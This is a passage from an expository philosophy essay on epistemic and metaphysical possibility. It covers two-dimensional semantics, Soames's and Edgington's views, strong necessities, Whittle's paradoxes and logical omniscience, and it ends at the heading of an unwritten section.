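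Write Ap for "it is a priori that p". Two principles about apriority look safe. One is that what is a priori is true. The other is that what is a priori is necessarily a priori, because whether reasoning can establish something shouldn't depend on how anybody behaved in 1888. But together they imply that everything a priori is necessary:

1. Ap → p. (What is a priori is true.)
2. □(Ap → p). (Line 1 is a law about apriority, so it holds necessarily.)
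3. □(Ap → p) → (□Ap → □p). (This is closure for □.)
4. □Ap → □p. (From lines 2 and 3.)
5. Ap → □Ap. (What is a priori is necessarily a priori.)
6. Ap → □p. (From lines 4 and 5.)

By line 6, Jack the Ripper could not have been innocent. With two accessibility relations between worlds, the only way to avoid this is to give up line 5. Line 1 requires the relation for A to be reflexive, which also makes line 2 true. A world where the Ripper chose a better life is therefore accessible from itself, so his guilt is not a priori there. The armchair reasoning that he was guilty would fail in that world because he had reformed.

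The view has a further problem with impossible hypotheses. According to Kripke, Aristotle could not have been a robot, because nothing that wasn't human could have been *him*. But reasoning alone can't rule out that he was one. The two-relation view therefore needs an impossible world in which Aristotle himself is a robot. Schwarz asks how we could discover that he was one. We might find out that aliens had planted a humanoid robot in ancient Greece, and that it called itself "Aristotle", studied with Plato and taught Alexander the Great. Nothing in this story is impossible. If an ordinary possible world is enough to represent the hypothesis, we don't need an impossible one, but we do need to explain why we describe that world in two different ways.

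### Two ways to evaluate a sentence

If we consider the world with the alien robot as actual, we suppose that it is the world we live in, and so that Aristotle was a robot. If we consider it as counterfactual, we take it for granted that Aristotle was human and treat this world as an alternative to ours. It then contains a robot that people call "Aristotle" but that isn't Aristotle. Robert Stalnaker, Frank Jackson and David Chalmers have each developed a version of the view that both kinds of possibility involve the same worlds, considered as actual for epistemic possibility and as counterfactual for counterfactual possibility.

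To make this precise, two-dimensional semantics evaluates sentences at pairs of worlds. "p is true at (w, v)" means that if we live in w, p is true of v. The clauses for □ and A are:

> □p is true at (w, v) if and only if p is true at (w, u) for every world u.

> Ap is true at (w, v) if and only if p is true at (u, u) for every world u.

□ keeps the actual world fixed and evaluates p at alternatives to it, while A varies which world we suppose is actual and evaluates p at that same world.

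The example uses the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" and two worlds. In h1, Venus is the bright body in both the evening and morning skies. In h2, Venus is the bright body in the evening sky, but Mercury is the one in the morning sky. Each row of the table corresponds to a world considered as actual.

| "Hesperus is Phosphorus" | Evaluated at h1 | Evaluated at h2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 considered as actual | True | True |
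| h2 considered as actual | False | False |

If we live in h1, both names refer to Venus, and Venus is identical to itself in both worlds. If we live in h2, "Phosphorus" refers to Mercury, which is not Venus in either world. If these are the only worlds and h1 is actual, the sentence is necessary because the top row contains only "true". It isn't a priori because the diagonal from top left to bottom right contains a "false".

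The table also fits Kripke's account of how we know such necessities. With p for "Hesperus is Phosphorus", □p is false if h2 is actual, so we can't know □p by reasoning alone. But p → □p is true at both places on the diagonal, so it is a priori that *if* Hesperus is Phosphorus, it is necessarily so. Astronomers established p by observation, and □p follows from p and this conditional.

The Ripper example has the opposite pattern. A butcher commits the murders in j1 and a sailor commits them in j2, with the other man innocent in each case.

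| "Jack the Ripper was guilty" | Evaluated at j1 | Evaluated at j2 |
|---|---|---|
| j1 considered as actual | True | False |
| j2 considered as actual | False | True |

The diagonal contains only "true", so the sentence is a priori. But each row contains a "false", so the sentence isn't necessary, whichever man was the murderer.

The table also shows that the derivation fails at line 2. Let p now be "Jack the Ripper was guilty". Ap is true at every pair, but p is false at (j1, j2), so □(Ap → p) is false at (j1, j1). Line 1 still holds because a law of this logic only has to be true on the diagonal, where we evaluate a sentence at the world we suppose to be ours. A law can therefore hold without holding necessarily. Line 5 also holds, since the truth of Ap doesn't depend on the pair at which we evaluate it.

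This account still uses accessibility relations. In *A logic for epistemic two-dimensional semantics*, Fritz gives both operators the usual kind of clause, but with relations between pairs instead of single worlds. The relation for □ links a pair to every pair in its row, and the relation for A links it to every pair on the diagonal. The simpler view therefore went wrong by trying to relate single worlds.

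### Kripke's explanation of apparent contingency

Kripke had already come close to this idea with his example of people who have the same evidence as the early observers but are looking at two planets. They live in a world like h2, so what they say with "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is false (the bottom right cell of the first table).

But asking what other people's words would mean in h2 is different from asking what we should conclude, in our own words, if we turn out to live there. The answers agree for planets but differ for "Language exists", one of Chalmers's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* uses to distinguish the two methods. Nobody can say "Language exists" falsely, because saying it takes a language. Yet we know from experience that language exists, and a world that contains only a lump of salt is coherent. If we fill in the diagonal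 by asking what speakers would say in each world, the salt world has no entry and every remaining entry is "true", so the sentence would wrongly count as a priori.

Kripke wanted to explain why certain necessary truths seem contingent and did not offer a general test of apriority, so this isn't an objection to him. But anyone who wants to use the diagonal as such a test has to fill it in by the second method. With that method, we suppose that there is only a lump of salt and conclude that there is no language, without needing anyone in the salt world to say so.

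### "I", "now" and centred worlds

Words such as "now" provide a separate reason to evaluate sentences at pairs. Rabern (2016), in *Index, context, and the content of knowledge*, credits the argument to the logician Hans Kamp. "It is raining" and "It is raining now" seem to be true at the same times. But "It will be the case that it is raining" is about future weather, while "It will be the case that it is raining now" is about the weather at the time of speaking. Explaining this difference requires two times, the time of speaking and a time that "it will be the case that" can shift. "Actually" requires two worlds for a similar reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example, "It is possible for everything that is actually red to be shiny", is true if there is a possible world where everything that is red in our world is shiny.

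So pairs of worlds weren't invented to rescue apriority from the collapse. But grammar alone doesn't support their epistemic use, because it leaves open what the first member of a pair represents. Rabern mentions sentences that require three points in time, such as "Once everyone then alive would be dead", and nobody takes this to show that there are three kinds of possibility.

"I" and "now" also show that a world is not quite enough to represent what someone might find out. Suppose Nora loses her memory and then reads a complete description of the world. It includes Nora, standing in one corridor, and Paul, standing in another just like it. She could know everything in the description and still wonder which of the two she is. Philosophers therefore use *centred* worlds, each with a marked person and time. "I am Nora" is true at a world centred on Nora and false at the same world centred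 on Paul.

David Kaplan's theory of words like "I", "here" and "now", on which many later versions draw, treats the situation in which someone speaks as a centred world. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with "I am here now", spoken by whoever gives the American president's inaugural address in 2009. The speaker is Barack Obama in the first world, John McCain in the second and Hillary Clinton in the third. Obama attends McCain's inauguration but not Clinton's, so what he says in the first world is true of the second and false of the third, and is therefore contingent. But the diagonal, which records whether each speaker's statement is true in the world where it is made, contains only "true", because each speaker is at the place where they are speaking.

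Centring adds no new ways for the world to be, because a centred world is just an ordinary world with a mark added. One world can now correspond to several epistemic possibilities, but Fritz proves that this makes no difference to the logic of "necessarily", "actually" and "a priori". So it is still fair to call this a view with one set of worlds.

### What determines the diagonal

Jackson's version of the view starts from how people use words. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and rivers of Twin Earth is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O. If we found that we lived there, we would conclude that water is XYZ. If we live on Earth, where water is H₂O, we should say that Twin Earth has something other than water in its lakes. Jackson calls the first pattern of judgments the "A-intension" (for "actual") of "water" and the second its "C-intension"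 (for "counterfactual").

According to Jackson, speakers of a language can coordinate because they share the A-intensions of their words. When I ask you to pass the salt, we both know roughly which white stuff I mean, even if we know no chemistry. Jackson also points out that people widely agree about cases like Twin Earth. Critics reply that a speaker can use a name such as "Gödel" competently without having a rule that identifies Gödel in every possible situation. That is plausible for rules that people could state, but Jackson compares these rules to those of grammar, which speakers follow without being able to state.

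Chalmers focuses less on what speakers have in common than on what an individual could work out by ideal reasoning. In his terminology, a world *verifies* a sentence if the sentence is true there when we consider the world as actual, and *satisfies* it if the sentence is true there when we consider the world as counterfactual. If h1 is the world we live in, h2 verifies "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" but doesn't satisfy it.

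Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, calls a maximally specific way things might be a "scenario", and requires that a sentence is epistemically possible exactly when some scenario verifies it. A scenario verifies a sentence if we can rule out, by reasoning alone, that the scenario is actual and the sentence false. To apply this test, we have to describe the scenario without words such as "water" and "Hesperus", whose reference depends on which world is actual. Otherwise someone could describe Twin Earth as a world without water, which is correct only if we consider it as counterfactual.

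Chalmers's central thesis is that a sentence is a priori if and only if every scenario verifies it. Speaks (2007), in *More than you ever wanted to know about epistemic two-dimensionalism*, objects that this is true by definition if scenarios are just complete hypotheses that reasoning alone can't rule out. If S is a priori, then so is "if this scenario is actual, then S" for any scenario, so every scenario verifies S. If S is not a priori, then reasoning can't rule out its negation, so some complete hypothesis includes the negation, and that scenario doesn't verify S. The thesis then doesn't explain why anything is a priori. For example, the only reason no scenario contains something that is red and green all over is that reasoning rules it out.

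Chalmers accepts that the thesis is true by definition on this approach, and defends the framework by what it can explain. But there is a more substantial thesis available. Suppose that scenarios are centred worlds, and that each is a way things might have been. Then the central thesis requires that:

> For every hypothesis that reasoning alone cannot rule out, some way things might have been verifies it.

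The view with one set of worlds requires that each impossible-sounding hypothesis be verified by some ordinary possible world, and no definition guarantees this. The best evidence for it is that it holds in Kripke's own examples, where the verifying worlds contain two planets, a strange liquid or an alien robot.

Whether the pattern holds without exception is much more controversial. Mallozzi (2018) argues in *Two Notions of Metaphysical Modality* that followers of Kripke should not expect it to. They think what is possible depends on the natures of things, so they have no reason to assume that it matches what reasoning leaves open. They can accept both ways of evaluating a sentence and still deny that every coherent hypothesis corresponds to a genuine possibility. They would be right if there were a "strong necessity", a necessary truth that some coherent hypothesis denies but that no possible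 world falsifies, even when considered as actual.

### Knowledge inside the scope of "necessarily"

The clause for A doesn't mention any particular agent. To model what someone knows, we can restrict it to worlds that the agent cannot rule out:

> Kp is true at (w, v) if and only if p is true at (u, u) for every u such that vRu.

Two-dimensional semantics allows for people not knowing a necessary truth when they lack evidence for it, but not when they lack only a proof. If the evening star and the morning star are actually the same planet, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is necessary, but early observers don't know it if they can't rule out a scenario in which the two are different bodies. Fermat's last theorem remains a problem. Chalmers counts a hypothesis as ruled out if reasoning could refute it, however much that takes, so no scenario verifies the denial of the theorem. The analysis therefore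 still implies that mathematicians in 1700 knew the theorem.

A problem also arises when K occurs inside the scope of □ or ◇. *The problem of factives for sense theories* (Forbes 2011) presents it using "establishes", but it arises for "knows" too. In a third world, h3, Venus has a moon and never appears in the evening. Mercury appears there instead, and an astronomer has found that the bright body in the evening sky has no moon. The evening body is therefore moonless in every world that this astronomer can't rule out. Let m be "Hesperus has a moon", let h1 be actual, and assume that "Hesperus" refers to whatever the evening body actually is.

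- m is true at (h1, h3). If we live in h1, "Hesperus" refers to Venus, which has a moon in h3.
- K¬m is true at (h1, h3). At each world the astronomer can't rule out, considered as actual, "Hesperus" refers to a body without a moon.

So ◇(m ∧ K¬m) is true at (h1, h1), which means that Hesperus could have had a moon while someone knew that it had none. But this is impossible, because nobody can know something false. Philosophers call this the nesting problem, since it arises when one operator is nested inside the other. The two-dimensional clauses avoid the collapse by making □(Ap → p) fail, and they create the nesting problem by making □(Kp → p) fail in the same way. Scott Soames used a version of the collapse derivation to argue that two-dimensional semantics is false.

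Fritz considers whether we could accept that □(Ap → p) fails, so that something could have been a priori but false. People tend to reason that whatever is a priori is true, and that this is no accident. On the two-dimensional view, however, "whatever is a priori" plausibly ranges over ways of dividing up worlds considered as actual, and it isn't clear what it would mean for one of these to be true at a counterfactual world. Still, Williamson holds that it is a priori, though contingent, that there is at least one believer. If he is right, it could have been a priori that there was a believer even though there were none. Fritz finds this hard to accept, and doesn't decide between accepting it and amending the theory. Accepting the same failure for knowledge looks even worse, because the principle that people can know only what is true is about as firm as any in epistemology.

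Another reply is that "Someone establishes that Hesperus has no moon" perhaps sounds contradictory in this setting only because we misread it as "Hesperus is such that someone establishes that *it* has no moon". That reading would move the name out of the scope of "establishes" and make it refer to Venus. Forbes, who discusses this reply for a related theory of names, rewrites the sentence as "Someone establishes the fact that Hesperus has no moon", which makes it harder to move the name. The new sentence sounds just as contradictory. He admits that this doesn't refute every possible rereading, but thinks there is no independent reason to believe in any of them.

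A simple fix is to add the requirement that Kp is true at (w, v) only if p is true at (w, v). This restores □(Kp → p) but gives the wrong result in a variation on the example. Suppose that Venus also has no moon in h3, and that the astronomer has never observed Venus. Under the new clause, the astronomer knows from observations of Mercury that Hesperus has no moon, where "Hesperus" refers to Venus. The same fix for A would make it contingent whether the Ripper's guilt is a priori, which is the absurd result that two-dimensional semantics was supposed to avoid.

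Chalmers's own account of verbs such as "believes" does better. As Speaks explains it, a report of someone's belief is true only if the person has a belief that is true at the same counterfactual worlds as the reported sentence and has a similar enough pattern of truth at worlds considered as actual. If we treat "knows" the same way, then in both versions of the story the astronomer in h3 doesn't know that Hesperus has no moon, because the astronomer's belief is about Mercury and our sentence is about Venus.

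The drawback of this solution is that K no longer depends only on which worlds an agent can rule out. It also depends on what the agent's thoughts are about, which R doesn't specify. Forbes also points out that "it is a priori that" remains a problem even if "knows" does not, because Chalmers needs that operator to depend only on the diagonal. Fritz notes that Chalmers has since discussed a different analysis of apriority, which would change the assessment of the nesting argument.

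### Stalnaker's diagonal

Stalnaker uses the same tables without claiming that the diagonal shows what is a priori. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* classifies his version as "metasemantic" (about the facts that give words their meanings) and Jackson's and Chalmers's versions as epistemic. For Stalnaker, each row represents what a sentence would express in one world, given what its words mean there. The diagonal represents the information that the sentence is true, whatever it means.

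This helps to explain how people communicate when they don't fully know what their words mean. Suppose someone tells an early observer that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If h1 is actual, what the speaker says is true in every world, so it can't rule anything out. But the observer doesn't know whether they live in h1 or h2, and the sentence would be false if people used it in h2. By accepting that the speaker has said something true, the observer rules out h2 and learns some astronomy.

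Read this way, the diagonal is a poor guide to apriority. In a world where "bachelor" means only someone with a first degree, people who say "Bachelors are unmarried" say something false. So the diagonal of that sentence contains a "false", although the sentence, as we use it, is a priori. "Language exists" is true wherever someone says it, so its diagonal contains no "false", although the sentence isn't a priori. Chalmers avoids both results by holding the speaker's own understanding of the sentence fixed. He thinks that, with enough reasoning, a speaker can work out from this understanding which scenarios verify the sentence. Stalnaker doesn't assume that speakers have any such a priori access to the conditions under which their sentences are true, and he treats what our words mean as something else we learn from experience.

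Stalnaker's version therefore requires less argument. Its worlds are ways things might have been, and it doesn't need one for every hypothesis that reasoning can't rule out. But it has to treat many kinds of ignorance as partly ignorance about language. That is plausible for the early observers, since in h2 both the sky and the reference of "Phosphorus" are different. It is less plausible for Fermat's last theorem. There are worlds where people use the same symbols to say something false, but mathematicians who wondered whether the theorem was true weren't wondering what its symbols meant.

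## The view that epistemic possibility needs its own set of worlds

Suppose that the laws of nature are the same in every way things might have been, and that one of them is that nothing travels faster than light. Reasoning alone can't establish this law, so it can't rule out the hypothesis that some signal outruns light. On the view with one set of worlds, some way things might have been must therefore verify this hypothesis. A defender of that view could handle "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" by considering a world with two planets as actual. That doesn't help here, because every possible world has our laws, and supposing that we live in a world doesn't change whether it obeys them. If there is even one case like this, some ways things might be are not ways things might have been under any description.

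### World-states

Soames (2005), in *Kripke on Epistemic and Metaphysical Possibility*, gives an account of what the additional worlds could be. Soames treats possible worlds as "world-states", which are very detailed properties of the whole universe. Ordinary objects have some properties that they could not have lacked. According to Kripke, for example, a wooden desk could not have been made of metal. But someone who has never seen the desk can coherently suppose that it is metal, and can't know a priori that it isn't. Similarly, there are world-states that the universe could not have been in, but that we can conceive of it being in and can't rule out a priori. These world-states are epistemically possible but metaphysically impossible. When we examine the desk and find that it is wooden, we rule out world-states in which that very desk is metal. On the view that there is only one set of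 worlds, we rule out only ordinary worlds in which a metal desk stands in the same place.

Soames also explains how we find out what is possible by finding out what is actual. Each epistemically possible world-state comes with others that would be possible if it were actual. If the desk is reddish-brown mahogany, it could have had a different stain but could not have been oak, and if it is oak, it could not have been mahogany. This is much like a two-dimensional table, which has a row of alternatives for each world considered as actual. But every row of the table has the same worlds, and names may change their reference from row to row. For Soames, "this desk" refers to the same desk throughout, and which worlds are possible depends on which is actual.

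Adding worlds doesn't by itself explain the example of Jack the Ripper, whose guilt seemed to be a priori but not necessary. *Soames on Kripke*, by Stephen Yablo, reports that Soames is suspicious of such examples. He objects that a student who is asked who did something can't earn a mark by stipulating that "N" names whoever did it and then answering "N did". But Soames accepts that some truths containing "actual" are both contingent and a priori, such as "The length of this stick is the actual length of this stick". Their truth depends both on the world we are describing and on which world is actual, so the view still has to evaluate some sentences at pairs of worlds.

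### Soames's two routes

Soames finds two arguments in Kripke for necessary truths that we can know only through experience. One of them, the essentialist argument, leads to additional worlds. We know a priori that if a desk is not made of metal, it could not have been made of metal. But we need observation to learn that this desk is not made of metal. So the fact that it is not made of metal is a necessary truth that we know only through observation. The same argument applies to Kripke's being human and to gold's having atomic number 79.

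Soames doesn't think that it applies to "Hesperus is Phosphorus". If a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence says, this sentence says that Venus is identical to Venus, and nobody needs a telescope to know that. For this case, Kripke relied on the early observers' evidence, which they could equally have had if the two names had referred to different planets. Soames objects that this shows only that they could not know a priori that the *sentence* was true. To reach a conclusion about what the sentence says, Kripke would need a further principle:

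> If someone understands a sentence and knows what it expresses, then they believe what it expresses if and only if they accept the sentence, and evidence justifies the belief if and only if it justifies accepting the sentence.

Kripke's own character Pierre is a counterexample to the principle. Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie" because of postcards he has seen. He now lives in London but doesn't realize it is the city on the postcards, and he rejects "London is pretty". He understands both sentences, and they mean the same, so the principle implies that he both believes and does not believe that London is pretty. Soames considers replacing the sentences with descriptions, such as "the city on the postcards" and "the city I live in", and gets the same contradiction.

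Soames concludes that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is probably a priori after all. This is awkward for anyone who hoped that extra worlds would explain the early observers' ignorance, because there would then be no epistemically possible world-state in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus. The observers must have been ignorant of something else, such as whether the body visible in the evening was the one visible in the morning.

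Kripke extended the argument from evidence to other cases. He took "This table might have turned out to be made of ice" to mean that there might have been a table just like this one, in the same place, that was made of ice. That is an ordinary possibility, so this reading fits the view with one set of worlds. In *The Philosophical Significance of The Kripkean Necessary Aposteriori*, Soames (2006) blames this argument for an attempt to revive the orthodoxy that Kripke had overthrown.

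In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke recommends asking whether a particular person knows something on a priori evidence. *Soames on Kripke* therefore replies that he wasn't asking what is knowable a priori in principle. Perhaps someone could know a priori the proposition that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses, but it doesn't follow that *we* know it that way. Yablo proposes that a person knows something a priori if their understanding of the sentence guarantees that the proposition it expresses is true. Understanding "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" requires being able to say what each refers to. But people can do this, as Soames agrees, without realizing that the names refer to the same planet. Yablo's principle gives only a sufficient condition for a priori knowledge, so it can't prove that the early observers lacked such knowledge, but it does show how they could have fully understood the sentence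 and still needed astronomy to know it was true.

*Kripke's sole route to the necessary a posteriori* (Eaker 2014) claims that the argument Soames rejects isn't in *Naming and Necessity*. The text gives Soames some support, since Kripke says that we lack a priori knowledge *because* we could have had the same evidence about two planets. But Kripke never states the principle that the Pierre case refutes.

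### Edgington's two families

Edgington (2011), in *Dois tipos de possibilidade*, a Portuguese translation of a 2004 paper, starts from everyday speech and reaches a similar separation by distinguishing two basic uses of "possible". We use the word epistemically when we wonder whether something is so. In the other use, we say what things can or can't do. For example, one car can do a hundred miles an hour, although it never will, and another can't. What a car can do depends on how things are now and on the laws of nature, and it changes when the car wears out or someone improves it.

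Each use has an absolute version. Something is absolutely impossible in the metaphysical sense if it is impossible at every time. It is absolutely impossible in the epistemic sense if people can rule it out whatever information they have, which Edgington equates with ruling it out a priori.

Edgington argues that neither family is stronger than the other. In her first example, guards at 10 Downing Street find a large ticking parcel. For all they know, it is about to explode, but it contains a seventeenth-century clock back from repair, and there is no real possibility of an explosion. She takes an example of the reverse from Kripke. The astronomer Leverrier introduced "Neptune" as a name for whatever planet was disturbing the orbits of others, so he could know a priori that if Neptune existed, it caused the disturbances. But something could have knocked Neptune off course millions of years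 earlier, and then it would not have caused them.

The parcel example shows this only for what is possible at a particular time, since someone could presumably have put a bomb in the parcel earlier. For the absolute notions, Edgington imagines that Chinese astronomers independently discover Neptune and call it "Buddha". "Neptune is Buddha" is then necessary but not a priori, like "Hesperus is Phosphorus". She adds in a note that metaphysical possibility is narrower in an intuitive sense, because many epistemic possibilities are not real possibilities, while uncontrived examples of the reverse are hard to find.

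If the families are independent, we have to decide which one logic is about. Take the argument "Hesperus is bigger than the Moon, so Phosphorus is bigger than the Moon". The premise could not have been true while the conclusion was false. But someone who accepts the premise and rejects the conclusion has made a mistake in astronomy, not in reasoning. By contrast, Leverrier needed no further information to infer "Neptune causes these disturbances" from "Neptune exists", although Neptune could have existed without causing them. Edgington concludes that an argument is valid when its conclusion can be reached a priori from its premises.

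Ian McFetridge objected that logical necessity should be the strongest kind. If an argument from A to B is valid, it should stay valid when we add any further premise C, and so it should be true that if A and C had been true, B would have been true. The argument from Neptune's existence to its causing the disturbances fails this test, because if Neptune had existed and gone off course long ago, it would not have caused them. Edgington replies that a valid argument supports "if A is true, B is true", and that the counterfactual conditional concerns the other kind of possibility. She also uses McFetridge's reasoning against people who identify logical with metaphysical necessity. They would have to count "There is water in this bottle, so there is H₂O in it" as valid, even with the added premise that our theory of water's chemistry is completely wrong.

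### Strong necessities

The example of light comes from Edgington, who uses it against the two-dimensional view. She thinks the laws of nature are metaphysically necessary. We say that some plants *can't* grow in freezing temperatures, and that others never have but could have, which suggests that a law is more than a regularity. She also thinks Kripke's examples of what might have been are convincing because we take them to be compatible with the laws. Kripke says that Nixon could have been a Democrat, but this would be much less clear if genes determined people's politics firmly enough to rule it out.

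A defender of the one-set view can still reply that "can't" in the sentence about plants has a restricted meaning, as it does in "a prisoner in chains can't run away", and that the laws themselves could have been different.

Chalmers calls a truth a "strong necessity" if it is necessary, not a priori, and true at every world considered as actual. He discusses several philosophical views that imply strong necessities. On one, the laws of our world hold in every world. On another, an omniscient being exists necessarily, although reasoning can't prove it. Let g be "An omniscient being exists". If this kind of theism is right, there are too few ordinary worlds to represent what people don't know:

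1. g is not a priori, so reasoning alone cannot rule out ¬g.
2. If every hypothesis that reasoning can't rule out has a world that verifies it, some world verifies ¬g.
3. Unlike "Hesperus", the words in g don't change their reference with the world we consider as actual. So a world verifies ¬g only if ¬g is true there when we consider it as counterfactual.
4. g is necessary, so there is no such world.

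If the accessible worlds all come from this set, g is true at every one of them, and the truth clause implies that every atheist knows that an omniscient being exists. No choice of R can prevent this, because R can only select from the worlds in the model. In the example of the fan and the lamp, let p be "the fan is running" and q "the lamp is on". Reasoning can't rule out any of the eight combinations of truth values for p, q and g, but ordinary worlds provide only the four in which g is true, so worlds for the other four are missing.

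Chalmers responds that there are no strong necessities. He takes the fact that ordinary worlds can handle Kripke's examples as evidence for this. Someone who already believes in necessary laws or a necessary God has little reason to be persuaded, since they think these cases differ from Kripke's in the relevant respect.

The dispute matters most for theories of consciousness. Some materialists hold that the physical facts necessitate the facts about consciousness, although nobody could derive the latter from the former by reasoning alone. Chalmers objects that this view requires a strong necessity. Kallestrup (2006), in *Physicalism, conceivability and strong necessities*, replies that Chalmers's own assumptions about meaning give us reason to believe in strong necessities in microphysics. If so, opponents of materialism must accept them too.

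### Building scenarios from sentences

Chalmers wants people who believe in strong necessities to be able to use his framework too, so he also gives a construction that doesn't mention ways things might have been. It starts with sentences that reasoning alone can't rule out. He calls such a sentence d "epistemically complete" if it leaves no question open, so that for every sentence s of the language, reasoning rules out either "d and s" or "d and not s". Two complete sentences are equivalent if each implies the other a priori. A scenario is a class of equivalent complete sentences, and it verifies whatever those sentences imply a priori.

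The small language with p, q and g has eight complete sentences, up to equivalence, one for each combination of truth values, and each gives a scenario. If g is a strong necessity, only the four scenarios where g is true are ways things might have been. We can let □ range over those four and let R link the actual scenario to any of the eight. Then □g is true, but Kg is false for an agent who can't rule out ¬g.

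A language that describes whole universes is much harder to construct. It has to allow infinitely long sentences and exclude words that competent speakers can use with different a priori connections. Chalmers also has to show that every sentence that a priori reasoning can't rule out is part of some complete one. He argues that we could in principle extend any true sentence with other truths until nothing is left open. Because this argument is a priori, it also applies to any hypothesis that reasoning can't rule out. He admits that this is not a proof, since it assumes that if completeness failed, reasoning could discover it.

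The construction makes it easy to represent uncertainty about what is possible. Chalmers suggests giving each scenario its own collection of worlds that would be possible if the scenario were actual, much as Soames does. If someone is unsure whether the laws could have been different, the laws could have been different in some of the scenarios accessible to that person but not in others.

Chalmers thinks these scenarios are most informative if a small vocabulary is enough to describe them all. If the ideal language has to include every word, the scenarios that verify a sentence may simply be those whose descriptions include it.

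### Whittle's paradoxes

A separate worry is that there may be too many scenarios for the idea to make sense. Whittle (2009), in *Epistemically Possible Worlds and Propositions*, first considers an account on which every complete and consistent description corresponds to an epistemically possible world. Let F be a logically simple property, such as being green. For any class X of worlds, logic allows that the worlds in X are F and no others are. So there must be a world where this is true. Call it w(X). Different classes yield different worlds, because they disagree about which worlds are F. A contradiction follows:

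1. Let Z be the class of all worlds w(X) that are not members of their own X.
2. If w(Z) is in Z, then by the definition of Z it is not in Z.
3. If w(Z) is not in Z, it meets the condition for membership, so it is in Z.

This is related to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The obvious response, which Chalmers adopts, is to allow only descriptions that reasoning can't rule out, because it may be a priori which worlds are F.

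Whittle's second argument against that version treats propositions as classes of epistemically possible worlds, each with a marked person and time. For each proposition P, consider the hypothesis that someone is questioning only P and has established nothing a priori. If reasoning can't rule this out, some world verifies it. Otherwise, someone could establish that fact a priori and nothing else, and there is a world where they do. Either way, each class of worlds has its own corresponding world, which leads to the contradiction again.

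David Kaplan found a similar problem for ordinary possible worlds, using the assumption that each proposition could be the only one that someone asserts. David Lewis replied that this is impossible for some propositions. Whittle argues that the reply doesn't work for epistemic possibility. On this account, denying that a hypothesis is epistemically possible means saying that someone could refute it a priori, and that produces another world. He concludes that any coherent account must exclude some hypotheses that nobody could rule out, which goes against the basic idea of epistemic possibility.

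Chalmers replies that there are too many scenarios to form a set, just as there is no set of all sets. The result that a set always has more subsets than members then doesn't apply to them. But this also means that what a sentence says can't always be a set of scenarios, so Chalmers treats it as a rule that gives a truth value at any scenario. For sentences of English, which are finite, he thinks a smaller stock of scenarios is enough, each described by at most countably many finite sentences. Whittle's argument doesn't affect models with a few worlds, like the one with the fan and the lamp. It also doesn't favor the one-set view, because Whittle thinks a similar argument applies when ordinary possible worlds are used in place of epistemic ones.

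### What the worlds have to distinguish

If there are no strong necessities, each scenario that Chalmers builds from sentences corresponds to at least one ordinary world with a marked person and time, so the choice between the two constructions makes little difference to what anyone knows. But if there is even one strong necessity, representing the ignorance of anyone who doesn't know it requires worlds that the one-set view doesn't include.

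Philosophers also disagree about what people know when they know something. Chalmers applies epistemic possibility to particular uses of sentences, or to the thoughts they express. "Bill is William" may be a priori for a speaker who uses the two names interchangeably but not for someone who learned them separately. Chalmers sees no good way to say which planet is Venus in a scenario where Hesperus and Phosphorus are different planets, so he describes ordinary objects in scenarios only by their qualities. Soames holds that people know propositions about the objects themselves. If a world-state includes Venus itself, and "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both still refer to it there, then Hesperus is Phosphorus in that world-state.

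If we identify what we know with a set of worlds, the choice of worlds determines how finely we can distinguish one piece of knowledge from another. As Whittle points out, if the worlds are ways things might have been, knowing that water is H₂O is the same as knowing that tigers are animals, because both claims are true in all such worlds. Scenarios distinguish the two, since reasoning alone establishes neither, but they don't distinguish Fermat's last theorem from "2 + 2 = 4".

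## Whether an epistemically possible world can be logically impossible

None of the worlds described so far can represent someone who doesn't know Fermat's last theorem for lack of a proof. Each of them obeys the rules of logic and contains nothing that reasoning could refute. If all accessible worlds are like this, the truth clause implies logical omniscience:

1. Suppose that Kp is true at w. Then p is true at every world accessible from w.
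2. Suppose that p logically entails q. Then q is true at every accessible world where p is true.
3. So q is true at every accessible world, and Kq is true at w.

Suppose Nora knows the rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers. These rules entail that 4,871 × 6,293 = 30,653,203, so by this argument she already knows that. But if someone asks her for the product, she will need a few minutes to work it out with a pencil.

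Jago (2006) lists seven forms of omniscience. In the strongest, people know everything that follows from what they know. In one of the weakest, anyone who knows "p and q" also knows p, which few people would want to deny. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) therefore describes the task as balancing idealization against the agent's logical abilities. The difficult case is someone like Nora, who reliably takes short logical steps but doesn't complete long chains of them.

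### Knowledge as information

The simplest response is to accept the conclusion and read K, as Schwarz suggests, as implicit knowledge, or what the agent's information settles. This notion is useful when, for example, an auditor asks what a company's accounts establish. The accounts can contain the information that money is missing before anybody adds up the figures, and the auditor wants to count everything that follows from them. People also have beliefs they have never put into words. In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, Jago (2013) gives the example of someone who plans for next week and so believes that the world won't end before then.

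Jago's rough test for an implicit belief is whether a sincere and attentive person would agree if asked. Nora passes this test for 7 × 8 = 56 but not for the long product, so the information reading goes well beyond implicit belief in this everyday sense. The information reading is also wrong for some practical purposes. In public-key encryption, anyone can obtain the key that encrypts a message, and this key and the encrypted text together determine the message. On the information reading, an eavesdropper who has both therefore implicitly knows the message, although the system is secure only because working it out would take too long.

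In 1962 Hintikka defended omniscience by arguing that Nora could not reasonably go on denying that she knows the product once someone had shown her an argument she would accept. Jago objects that some arguments are too long for anyone to follow, and that some people reject rules of inference that others use. If we instead require only that a proof exists, whether or not Nora would accept it, we merely repeat that the product follows from the rules, without explaining why this should have anything to do with knowledge.

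Another way to avoid logically impossible worlds is to divide an agent's beliefs into fragments. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He thought these beliefs belonged to different fragments, which guided different activities and were never all in use at once. On Stalnaker's similar view, each fragment has its own set of possible worlds. This works well for people who haven't combined two of their beliefs. Jago replies that a student may have every premise of a proof written on one page, believe their conjunction, and still not see what follows. Nora likewise has all the rules of multiplication in mind at once.

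### Awareness and algorithmic knowledge

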